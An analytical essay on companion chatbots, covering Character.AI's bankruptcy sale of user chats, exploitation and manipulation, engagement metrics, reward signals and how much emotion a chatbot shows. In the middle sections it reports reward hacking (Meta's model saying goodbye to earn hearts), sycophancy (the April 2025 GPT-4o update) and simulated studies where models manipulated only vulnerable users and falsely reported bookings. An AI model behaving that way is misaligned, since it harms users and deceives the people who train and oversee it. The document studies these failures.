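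A product can hold people's attention for more than an hour a day and still lose money. A company might pursue engagement anyway, partly because investors pay for growth. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, after it raised $150 million. Google later rehired its founders in a deal that Futurism puts at $2.7 billion. Investors were also subsidising the service for users, which makes it harder to describe the company simply as a profiteer. But a subsidy can end abruptly, and by then users may depend on the service.

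The companion market has grown despite Character.AI's failure. PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the first quarter of 2023.

### Who gets the chats

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets with court approval. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) names Disney as a "stalking horse", the bidder whose early offer sets the minimum for an auction. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, a year after demanding that the company stop using Disney characters. The licence excludes the consumer app and users' chat histories.

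A different buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for the app and the chats. It was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder a day later. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and the company then named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

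Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at about $24.7 million. Disney won its licence at $20 million. Neither sale is final as of 5 December 2026. The court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs withdraws, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

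Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 state attorneys general told the court that the chats covered users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the limits the company had voluntarily placed on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026). In November, a coalition of 42 opposed the sale of the platform. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors, and the data included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

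Objectors to the sale of Character.AI users' chats complained mainly that the company had promised not to sell this information. *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the privacy policy read "we do not sell personal information". The opening agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not restrict later transfers (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Oregon's justice department added that a buyer would not have to delete data when users asked (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*).

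The company replies that it is selling a working service, not a data set, and that the chats move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. It also says that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will go to the buyer. That answers the most serious objection, but the attorneys general also objected to the transfer of chats that users wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account may contain conversations from the age of 15, and the company's statement does not clearly exclude those. About 19 million other US accounts would still move.

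The company's argument has some force. It had said it would wind the platform down if nobody wanted to run it, so attached users could lose their companions if the court blocks the transfer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depends on an order that moves the chats without asking users again. But the court has options other than moving every chat or destroying every companion. The company could ask each user before moving that user's history, and the court could bind the buyer to the old privacy promises. Both would probably lower the price, at the creditors' expense, because some users would refuse or never answer and a bound buyer could do less with the data.

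A privacy promise may last only as long as the company that made it. A product team protects users better by deleting old chats on a schedule, or never storing the most sensitive ones, than by relying on a policy that may not bind a later owner, though the companion will then remember less.

### What exploitation and manipulation mean

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defends the view that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. On this definition, exploitation can leave the exploited person better off. Someone who charges a stranded traveller $1,000 for water exploits the traveller's thirst, even though the water saves the traveller's life. So the finding that people feel less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot does not show, on its own, that they are being treated fairly.

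A deal is exploitative when one side uses the other's weakness to get terms that a person with decent alternatives and a clear head would refuse. Selling something to people who badly need it is not enough to meet that test, since dentists charge people in pain. In a companion app, the terms include time and disclosure as well as money. An app that charges every subscriber $10 is not exploiting loneliness by doing so, but it would be if it detected its loneliest users and charged them $40.

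*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that takes advantage of weaknesses in a person's decision-making. This fits an app that secretly times its offers to a user's low moods. It fits less well when a chatbot openly sulks because the user wants to go to bed, since the pressure isn't hidden. Robert Noggle's older account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), fits that case better because it defines manipulation as pushing a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what would be appropriate. If the chatbot doesn't suffer, guilt about abandoning it is an inappropriate emotion in this sense.

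Exploitation and manipulation are wrongs that can occur separately. A company might exploit lonely people without manipulating them by openly charging an outrageous price. If a chatbot used false guilt to get a user to go out and meet a friend, that would be manipulation but not exploitation, because the company would gain nothing.

In Noggle's account, manipulators act on purpose, whereas a team may ship a dark pattern in good faith. Those designers deserve less blame at first, but they have no excuse for keeping the feature once they know why it works.

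### Arguments for selling companionship

The simplest argument for companions is that they bring relief. An hour of feeling heard is worth something to a person who has had a miserable day, even if the effect is gone by morning, just as a painkiller is useful even though it wears off. The best reply is that people take painkillers at a known dose and for a known purpose, whereas a companion's maker may profit from getting people to use it more. Relief is a reason to offer the product, but it doesn't justify every feature that prolongs its use.

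A stronger argument is that some lonely people have no alternative. A housebound widower who loses his chatbot does not gain a friend. If offering him nothing would be permissible, it seems odd to condemn a company for offering something that he wants and that helps him a little. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim, and it is hard to answer if the only choices are this product and no product. But a product team can also sell the same warm companion without guilt-tripping him, making badly timed offers or reserving the right to sell his chats. The fair comparison is between the current product and a better version the company could afford, and by that standard a company can wrong people it also helps.

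Limits on companion chatbots also restrict people's choices. Adults spend whole evenings on novels, football and video games without anyone rationing them, and limits that apply only to companions may imply that lonely people can't run their own lives. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop where thirteen researchers singled out humanlike presentation and sycophancy as clear risks. Some wanted designers to curb them, while others wanted to leave the decision to users.

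It is fair to call a compulsory limit on competent adults paternalistic, because it overrides their choices for their own good. That objection is weak when users set the limit themselves or when a company removes a manipulative tactic. If a chatbot stops pleading when someone says goodbye, for example, that person can still keep talking for as long as they want.

### Arguments that it exploits them

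In *Cruel Companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) make the broadest case that companion chatbots exploit lonely people. They adapt cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea that optimism is cruel when the thing people long for is an obstacle to their flourishing. On this view, a companion offers intimacy but cannot return it because it has nothing at stake, so the user's longing persists and the company turns it into revenue. They argue that the company has no interest in ending loneliness because its business depends on it.

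If this is right, gentler wording or better privacy would not be enough, since the problem is selling the relationship at all. The best reply is that many users understand what they have bought. A person can enjoy a companion as an interactive story, or as practice for difficult conversations, without expecting it to love them back. The argument also assumes that companions get in the way of human relationships, which the trials and year-long surveys have not established. I would apply the term "cruel companionship" only to users who want a reciprocal relationship, have some chance of finding one and stop looking, though nobody knows how common such users are.

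Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* that an AI system changes what people want over a long relationship. Engineers usually speak of aligning a system with those wants as if they were fixed. Someone who wanted ten minutes of company in January may want two hours by June, partly because of how the chatbot behaved. A chatbot that provides the two hours could seem to be doing exactly what the user wants.

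Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to score well on a short-term measure, such as conversation length, at the expense of the user's longer-term well-being. But friends change our preferences too, and somebody has to decide which preferences count. A company that favours a user's earlier preferences over their later ones may simply be imposing its own view of a good life. This difficulty is real, and Kirk and colleagues treat the conflict between present and future selves as a dilemma, but some changes are still easier to defend than others. Users who are away from the chatbot and know what the company was trying to increase can at least judge how their wants have changed.

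Cheong and colleagues warn that people who confide only in a chatbot may gradually lose the habit of patience and empathy. People learn both by dealing with friends who get tired, take offence or ask for something in return, and a chatbot has no such limits. The warning is plausible but largely untested, and the results of the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues suggest the opposite.

These arguments show that selling companionship to lonely people becomes exploitation when a company uses their loneliness to obtain money, time or personal information they would refuse to give in a calmer moment. They do not show that selling it is exploitation in itself.

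### What companies say they aim for

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An Updated Model Spec for More Capable and Beneficial AI* (2026) sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and an instruction is usually the clearest signal of what a person values. These values can conflict when a lonely user asks ChatGPT to talk all night, every night. The instruction is clear, but agency and care may favour a shorter conversation. OpenAI expects the model to use judgement in such cases, which makes its behaviour harder for outsiders to check than a fixed rule would.

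Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and it compares good engagement to the way people return to a trusted friend because the friend adds something to their lives. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

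Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, warned in the TED talk *Can AI Companions Help Heal Loneliness?* that companions built to maximise engagement could do enormous damage by drawing people away from one another, and proposed that companies optimise for human flourishing instead. Character.AI called itself an "entertainment platform" in its court papers. That suggests a more modest aim than flourishing, and a long session looks like success if the aim is to entertain.

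These statements matter less than the incentives around them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents govern what a model says, so a model could follow its principles inside an app whose prices and notifications violate them. How each company makes money is a better indication of the pressure it is under. When OpenAI announced advertising for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to optimise for time spent. Anthropic said a month later that Claude would carry no advertisements, partly because they would create a reason to maximise use. Replika relies mainly on subscriptions, so helping users flourish reduces its income if they then cancel. These incentives don't show that any company is insincere, but they are a reason to ask each one what it measures and whether it has ever given up revenue because of what it found.

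### Three tests for one feature

A team needs a test it can apply to features in its routine work, and three questions cover most of what it should check. Would users endorse the feature on reflection? Could the company disclose the feature and still keep it? Does the company still gain if the user's life improves and they use the product less?

Suppose the invented app limits free users and then offers them a subscription. In version A, the offer appears after 50 messages in a day, and a counter shows how many remain. In version B, software estimates the user's mood and shows the offer when the user seems upset. Of 10,000 free users who see an offer in a month, 100 subscribe under version A and 200 under version B. If the company judged an A/B test on revenue, it would choose version B, which brings in $2,000 a month instead of $1,000.

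**Endorsement on reflection.** A few weeks after people subscribe, the team should ask them, including those who have since cancelled, whether they are glad they subscribed and whether the offer came at a fair moment. It should ask outside the app and preferably not through the companion. Under version A, most would probably accept the limit as a condition of a free service, even if they disliked it. If many of the extra 100 subscribers under version B say they paid only because they could not face losing the conversation, the feature fails this test. Favourable answers are weaker evidence, because people who have become attached to the companion may defend whatever lets them keep it.

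**Disclosure.** The team can write the feature's purpose in one sentence and imagine it on the screen, since a paragraph deep in the terms of service does not count as disclosure. Version A's sentence would be "Free accounts include 50 messages a day." Version B's would be "We show this offer when you seem upset, because more people pay then." Few teams would show users the second sentence, and sales would presumably fall if they did. A feature that works only while users do not understand it is manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition. Passing this test is not enough, though, because a guilt trip can work even when users know its purpose.

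**Gain when use falls.** Suppose a subscriber who sends 3,000 messages a month makes two friends at a choir and drops to 100. The company's margin rises from $7 to $9.90 while the subscription lasts, then falls to nothing once the person cancels. If the service relied on advertising instead, the margin would fall from $3 to 10 cents straight away. Version B does worse than version A here, even though both sell the same subscription, because free users who are upset less often see fewer of its offers, which would reduce the company's earnings.

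Hardly any companion business passes this third test completely. Physiotherapists don't either, since they lose a patient whenever they cure one, but a professional body can stop them from practising. A companion team that fails the test should set up a similar check, such as giving someone whose pay does not depend on revenue the power to block a feature. It can also reduce the conflict of interest by letting subscribers pause without losing their history, so that someone who feels better for a month does not have to choose between paying for a companion they aren't using and having it deleted. In this example, the team should ship version A and give up the extra $1,000 a month.

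## Choosing the measure of success and the training signal

A team that judged its subscription offers on revenue alone would choose to show them when users are upset. Teams rarely judge a chatbot's replies on revenue, because a single reply seldom changes whether a user pays. Instead, they use something they can count sooner, such as messages, returning users or thumbs-up ratings, as a stand-in for product quality. Many use the same measure to train the chatbot and later to decide which version to release, so flaws in the measure shape the chatbot's character.

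### How a metric becomes behaviour

Suppose the invented app's team decides to measure success by the length of conversations. Its servers hold millions of replies, with a record of whether the user wrote back after each one. Engineers train a second, smaller model on this record to estimate how likely a user is to continue after a given reply, and they use that estimate as the reward signal.

The engineers can use the scores in two ways. The quicker one is to have the chatbot write several candidate replies and send only the one with the highest score. The slower one is to train the chatbot itself on the scores, as OpenAI does. Either way, the team then runs an A/B test and releases the new version if it lengthens conversations.

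If flattering people or ending every message with a question keeps them writing, replies that do this score higher and become more common, even if nobody decided that the chatbot should behave this way. The team may find out only by reading the conversations.

### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how its designers measured success in conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a user stops. They modelled a chat as a series of decisions, in which the system picks either a reply or a skill such as recommending a song, and looked for the choices that would produce the most turns. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session.

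The designers knew that a chatbot could easily inflate this number. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may get a few extra turns from people who then never come back. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months and also counted active users. Over that period, a skill that quickly books a ticket is worth having even though it shortens the session, because people come to trust the chatbot and return.

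A longer window filters out tricks that users get tired of, but not dependence, because someone who can't stop talking to XiaoIce raises the average every month. Zhou and colleagues raised this concern, asking whether a user should stay in control if she was isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. The longest text conversation they found lasted more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns, and they introduced a 30-minute timeout to protect users' health. The timeout probably lowered their score, since it splits one long session into several short ones.

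Two measures of engagement can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that people who had very long sessions with Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, went on to have fewer sessions, while those who came back most often kept each visit short. The data are correlational, so they don't show that cutting conversations short would bring people back. Still, a team would rate the first group as more engaged than the second if it counted turns per session instead of visits.

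Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, described its training method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company started from an open language model that it had tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It trained a small reward model on what users did after each reply. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, did not press the button that asks for a different reply, or both. For every message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

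The researchers tested each definition for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared those groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| A reply counts as good if the user | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the first two rows probably differ, but the last two may not. Rewarding replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. For a company that sells subscriptions, the second definition looks best because it brings many more people back while adding hardly any messages, so computing costs rise little.

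Explicit ratings were a poor target. Chai asked for a rating on about one reply in twenty, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so there was little to learn from them. Using a reward model to target four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but using one only to avoid one- and two-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 10%.

These results show that the method works, but the paper reports only relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean that retention went from 10% to 13% or from 3% to 3.9%. Parts of the paper also read like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

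Irvine and colleagues justify their choice by assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. The choice has some merit, since Chai's users wanted entertainment, paid annotators are slow and expensive, and a companion that everyone abandons after a day helps nobody. But a person who enjoys the chatbot and a person who can't stop using it produce the same usage data. Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention "may not perfectly align" with what a company cares about, but the measure it adds, average time spent per visiting user, has the same problem.

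### Training on what users say they like

User ratings seem a fairer measure than time spent, since users give them on purpose. Meta tried using ratings with its Meta AI assistant, where users can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing signals for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, so from the start hearts were a signal of retention as well as of a pleasing reply.

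In a live A/B test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the first version and 16% in the second. Safety scores also slipped; users rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right.

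Users also gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The statistics treat every message as independent, although one user may send hundreds. That makes the smaller gain, which only just reached significance, less certain than it appears.

The model earned its extra hearts by ending conversations, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly one. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Chai's signal favoured replies that keep people talking, while Meta's favoured replies that end the conversation, and neither company had asked for a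 particular conversational style. A team therefore needs to know when and why its users press a button before it trains a model on those presses.

More worryingly, a model may treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, a model that had started with almost entirely safe answers was encouraging those users.

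The researchers then reduced the susceptible users to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. To see why, suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 approvals, but giving those two encouragement instead earns 100, so training favours whatever helps the model tell the two groups apart.

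In the invented app, 2% would be 2,000 people. The approval rate would rise from 98% to 100%, and the team would probably celebrate.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes made the behaviour subtler. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded learned instead to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to identify the harmful models, because the tests lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

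Nobody has shown the same thing with real users, and Williams and colleagues designed their simulated ones to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. It does show that a harmful pattern can develop without anyone intending it and be hidden by an average. The risk seems higher for a companion than for most products because people tell it so much about themselves.

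### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of reliance on user approval making a product worse. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

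The update then passed almost every check. Its results on automated tests of behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided to launch based on an A/B test of thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which largely measured the same approval that training had just increased. A test like this can't reveal that approval was the wrong target, even if it confirms that the training worked.

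The main warning came from expert testers who found the model slightly off. According to OpenAI, some of them were more concerned about tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning about the version, known inside the company as HH. Users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily, and return rates had by then become an important measure. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

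These accounts may be compatible if the discussion never entered the formal test results. That would be a useful lesson for anyone designing a release process, because a warning in a chat channel cannot stop a launch.

OpenAI released HH anyway, and users complained straight away. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The company also acknowledged more serious effects, such as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Within days it returned to a March version called GG, which was somewhat less sycophantic than HH but still sycophantic, according to The New York Times. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

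OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers often dislike a change of tone, and nobody outside the company knows how many good updates OpenAI's testers had also called slightly off. If they had objected to every release, overruling them would have been reasonable. A team can find out how far to trust its own testers by recording their verdicts before each launch and checking later how often they were right.

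In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

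### What has changed since

OpenAI has changed how it describes success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating, and The New York Times quotes outside experts who found it safer.

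OpenAI still faced pressure to grow. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and called for work on speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday.

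OpenAI also had evidence of how much it gained from training on user approval. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning. If that is right, the signal mostly made the model more likeable. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 over the objections of people who had grown attached to it (Fortune, 2026).

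OpenAI is still proud of how often people use ChatGPT. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) opens with the finding that people use ChatGPT more often over time. That is unremarkable for a work tool, but the figure doesn't distinguish someone who uses it to write more spreadsheets from someone who talks to it instead of calling friends.

Outsiders have had little means of checking OpenAI's fixes. Three months after the episode, four former technology officials at US regulators noted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that the company had published no technical details of the fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked who had approved the launch, which OpenAI did not disclose in its account. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that training a model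 not to flatter may only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. Such a model would still do well on a simple sycophancy test.

### An A/B test that finds the gain and misses the harm

Even a team that measures harm can miss it, because harm is usually rarer than the benefit it accompanies. Suppose a companion app tests a warmer version of its chatbot on 3,000 users and keeps another 3,000 on the old one. The team records how many users return the following week and uses a detector that reads conversations to count how many show signs of emotional reliance.

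| | Old version | New version | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the next week | 1,800 (60%) | 1,890 (63%) | +3 points | 2.4 |
| Flagged for reliance | 15 (0.5%) | 24 (0.8%) | +0.3 points | 1.4 |

The last column divides each difference by the amount chance alone would typically produce. For the return rate, that amount is √(0.615 × 0.385 × 2/3,000), or about 1.26 percentage points, where 0.615 is the average of the two rates. Dividing the 3-point difference by 1.26 gives 2.4. By convention, a result above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The same calculation for reliance gives 0.3 divided by 0.21, or 1.4.

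In this test, the return rate rose by a twentieth, while flagged reliance rose by more than half. A report would probably say that the new version significantly improved retention and caused no significant increase in reliance. Both statements are true, but together they are badly misleading, because "not significant" means only that the test could not rule out chance. The plausible range for reliance runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.7, or from about 100 fewer flagged people to about 700 more across 100,000 weekly users.

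If the new version raises reliance from 0.5% to 0.8%, an experiment of this size will miss that harm about seven times in ten. The team would need about 11,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A team can run a smaller test if it knows which users are at risk. Suppose they all belong to the tenth of users who used the chatbot most before the test began. Among them, the same harm would be a rise from 5% to 8%, and about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect it. A team should therefore test its heaviest users separately, although it will then miss anyone whom the new version turns into a heavy user. A longer test would also help, since reliance may take months to develop and a week is only long enough to see who comes back.

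### Other measures and how each can be gamed

**Long-term satisfaction.** A company can ask people after three months whether they are glad they used the product. Their answers are harder to inflate with flattery than ratings given seconds after a reply. But the people who stayed are the easiest to survey. If 1,000 people join and 600 leave, a survey of the remaining 400 might find that 90% are satisfied. If only 30% of those who left would say the same, the figure for everyone is 54%. A company that surveys only those who stayed could also raise its score by driving dissatisfied users away sooner. It has to survey the people who left as well, and even then, some who stayed may say they are satisfied to defend their attachment to the chatbot.

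Long delays also make satisfaction difficult to train on. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. A team may instead train on a quicker signal that it believes correlates with long-term satisfaction, as Meta did with hearts.

An app can measure success by **goals the user sets**, such as calling a sister every week or stopping chatting by eleven, and ask later whether the user met them. This reflects people's own idea of a good life better than a general score does, and it gives credit for a short conversation that worked. But the chatbot can influence both the goal and the report. It might suggest easy goals, or ones such as "check in with me every day" that are about using the app. Users may also believe they succeeded when they didn't, as the people who dealt with the lying booking assistant would have.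 It is safer for users to set goals on a separate screen, without suggestions from the companion.

Wellbeing surveys come closest to measuring what a companion is supposed to improve, but the easiest way to game them is by choosing when to ask. The relief from a chat mostly fades within a day, so a survey right after a chat will make almost any friendly product look good. The team should instead survey users at random times, outside the app, and compare randomly assigned groups.

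Such surveys need many respondents. Detecting a difference of d = 0.1, half of what researchers call a small effect, takes about 1,600 completed surveys per group. If one user in five replies, the team must invite about 8,000 per group. The loneliest users may also be the least likely to reply.

All three measures are more trustworthy when the team keeps them out of the reward signal. Once a chatbot is trained on users' answers to wellbeing surveys, replies that merely change those answers will score as highly as replies that help people. The team can instead train on something narrower, such as trained reviewers' judgements of whether a reply was honest and kind, and save the surveys for judging the result. Reviewers have biases too, but the model has no information about the individual reviewer, so it can't adapt to one person's weak spots. A training signal may already be going wrong if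 users' ratings rise while testers like the replies less, if more messages end in a question, or if most of the extra use comes from people who were already heavy users.

**Limits that a launch may not breach.** A team can set in advance the largest rise in reliance it will accept, whatever the gain in retention. This suits rare and serious harms, which an average would hide. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour is a loose version of such a limit. A carelessly written limit is easy to get around. If the rule is "no significant increase", the team can pass by running a test too small to detect one, as happened with the warmer companion. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points, ten releases can triple a rate of 0.5% without breaking the rule. Staff can also adjust the detector or choose the threshold after seeing the results.

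A better rule requires the team to show that the harm is small. For the invented app, the rule could require the top of the plausible range for added reliance to be below 0.2 points, measured against a group that stays on an old version for a year. The warmer companion fails because its range reaches 0.7. If it is harmless, the team would need about 20,000 users in each group to have a good chance of showing that. Together, the two groups would include 40% of the app's weekly users, and the test would delay a feature that might keep 3,000 more people coming back. But releasing the feature now would expose all 100,000 weekly users to it and leave no comparison group for measuring its effects.

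## Setting how much emotion the chatbot shows

The companion that failed its launch limit was "warmer" than the old version, which could mean that it had a kinder tone, told people it loved them, or sulked when they mentioned a friend. A team that agrees to "cap emotional responses" has to say which of these it means, because the risks differ and capping one may not affect the others.

### Seven settings

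The replies in this table are invented.

| Setting | A reply with the setting turned up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of tone | "That sounds exhausting. I'm glad you told me." | Sliding into agreement with whatever the user says |
| Claims to have feelings | "I felt low all morning too." | The user believes it and acts on it |
| Declarations of love | "I'm in love with you." | The user counts on a relationship the company can end |
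| Claims to need the user | "I don't know what I'd do without you." | Leaving feels like desertion |
| Exclusivity | "Nobody knows you like I do." | Friends and family seem second-rate |
| Jealousy | "So who were you with last night?" | The user pays a price for having other company |
| Pace of intimacy | A pet name on day one, "soulmate" by day three | The user has little time to notice the change |

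The case for limiting a companion chatbot's expressions of need, exclusivity and jealousy is much stronger than the case for limiting its warmth. A chatbot can probably be very warm without telling users that it needs them, as a hospice nurse can with her patients. Feeling heard explained much of the relief in the short loneliness experiments, and a chatbot can make people feel heard without declaring love or need.

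Fiction complicates this decision because an adult writing a romance with a chatbot may want a jealous character. The character's jealousy doesn't harm the writer when it is directed at a rival in the story, but it could when it is directed at the writer's actual sister.

### How a team sets them

Developers can quickly change **persona instructions**, such as "be affectionate, but never say you miss the user", but users can undo them almost as quickly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for instance to talk "like we're close friends". Chatbots whose manner was set by instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

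Limits can also weaken in long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of xAI's chatbot Grok in which its companion for teenagers, a red panda called Good Rudi, eventually began answering in the adult characters' voices and with explicit content. The testers could not determine whether weak instructions or some other fault caused this.

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on example conversations in the style the team wants. It changes behaviour more consistently than instructions do, but it can also have unintended effects, including on accuracy.

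**Steering** changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Engineers add a second list, the steering vector v, at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation and λ sets the strength and direction. To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of replies to the same messages, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, it shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

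Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually lacks. It also changes several of the seven settings at once, because the training pairs mixed humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. Raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 also increased sycophancy on the researchers' tests from 37% to 89%.

**Output filters** are separate programs that check each reply before the user sees it and block or rewrite those that break a rule. They suit absolute rules, such as never claiming to need the user. A filter that looks for specific phrases will miss paraphrases, while a stricter one will replace harmless affection with a stock sentence, often when the conversation is at its most emotional. A filter that checks one reply at a time also can't detect how quickly the chatbot is becoming more affectionate. Calling the user a "soulmate"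 might be reasonable in the tenth month of a role-play but alarming on the third day.

### Wanting the chatbot and benefiting from it

Kirk and colleagues used their steering vector to run the most informative experiment so far on how much emotion a chatbot should show. They adjusted an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to five settings, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) through −0.5, 0 (unaltered) and 0.5 to 1 (intensely friendly). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender and race, to one setting. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about personal matters and half about UK policy. The researchers also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

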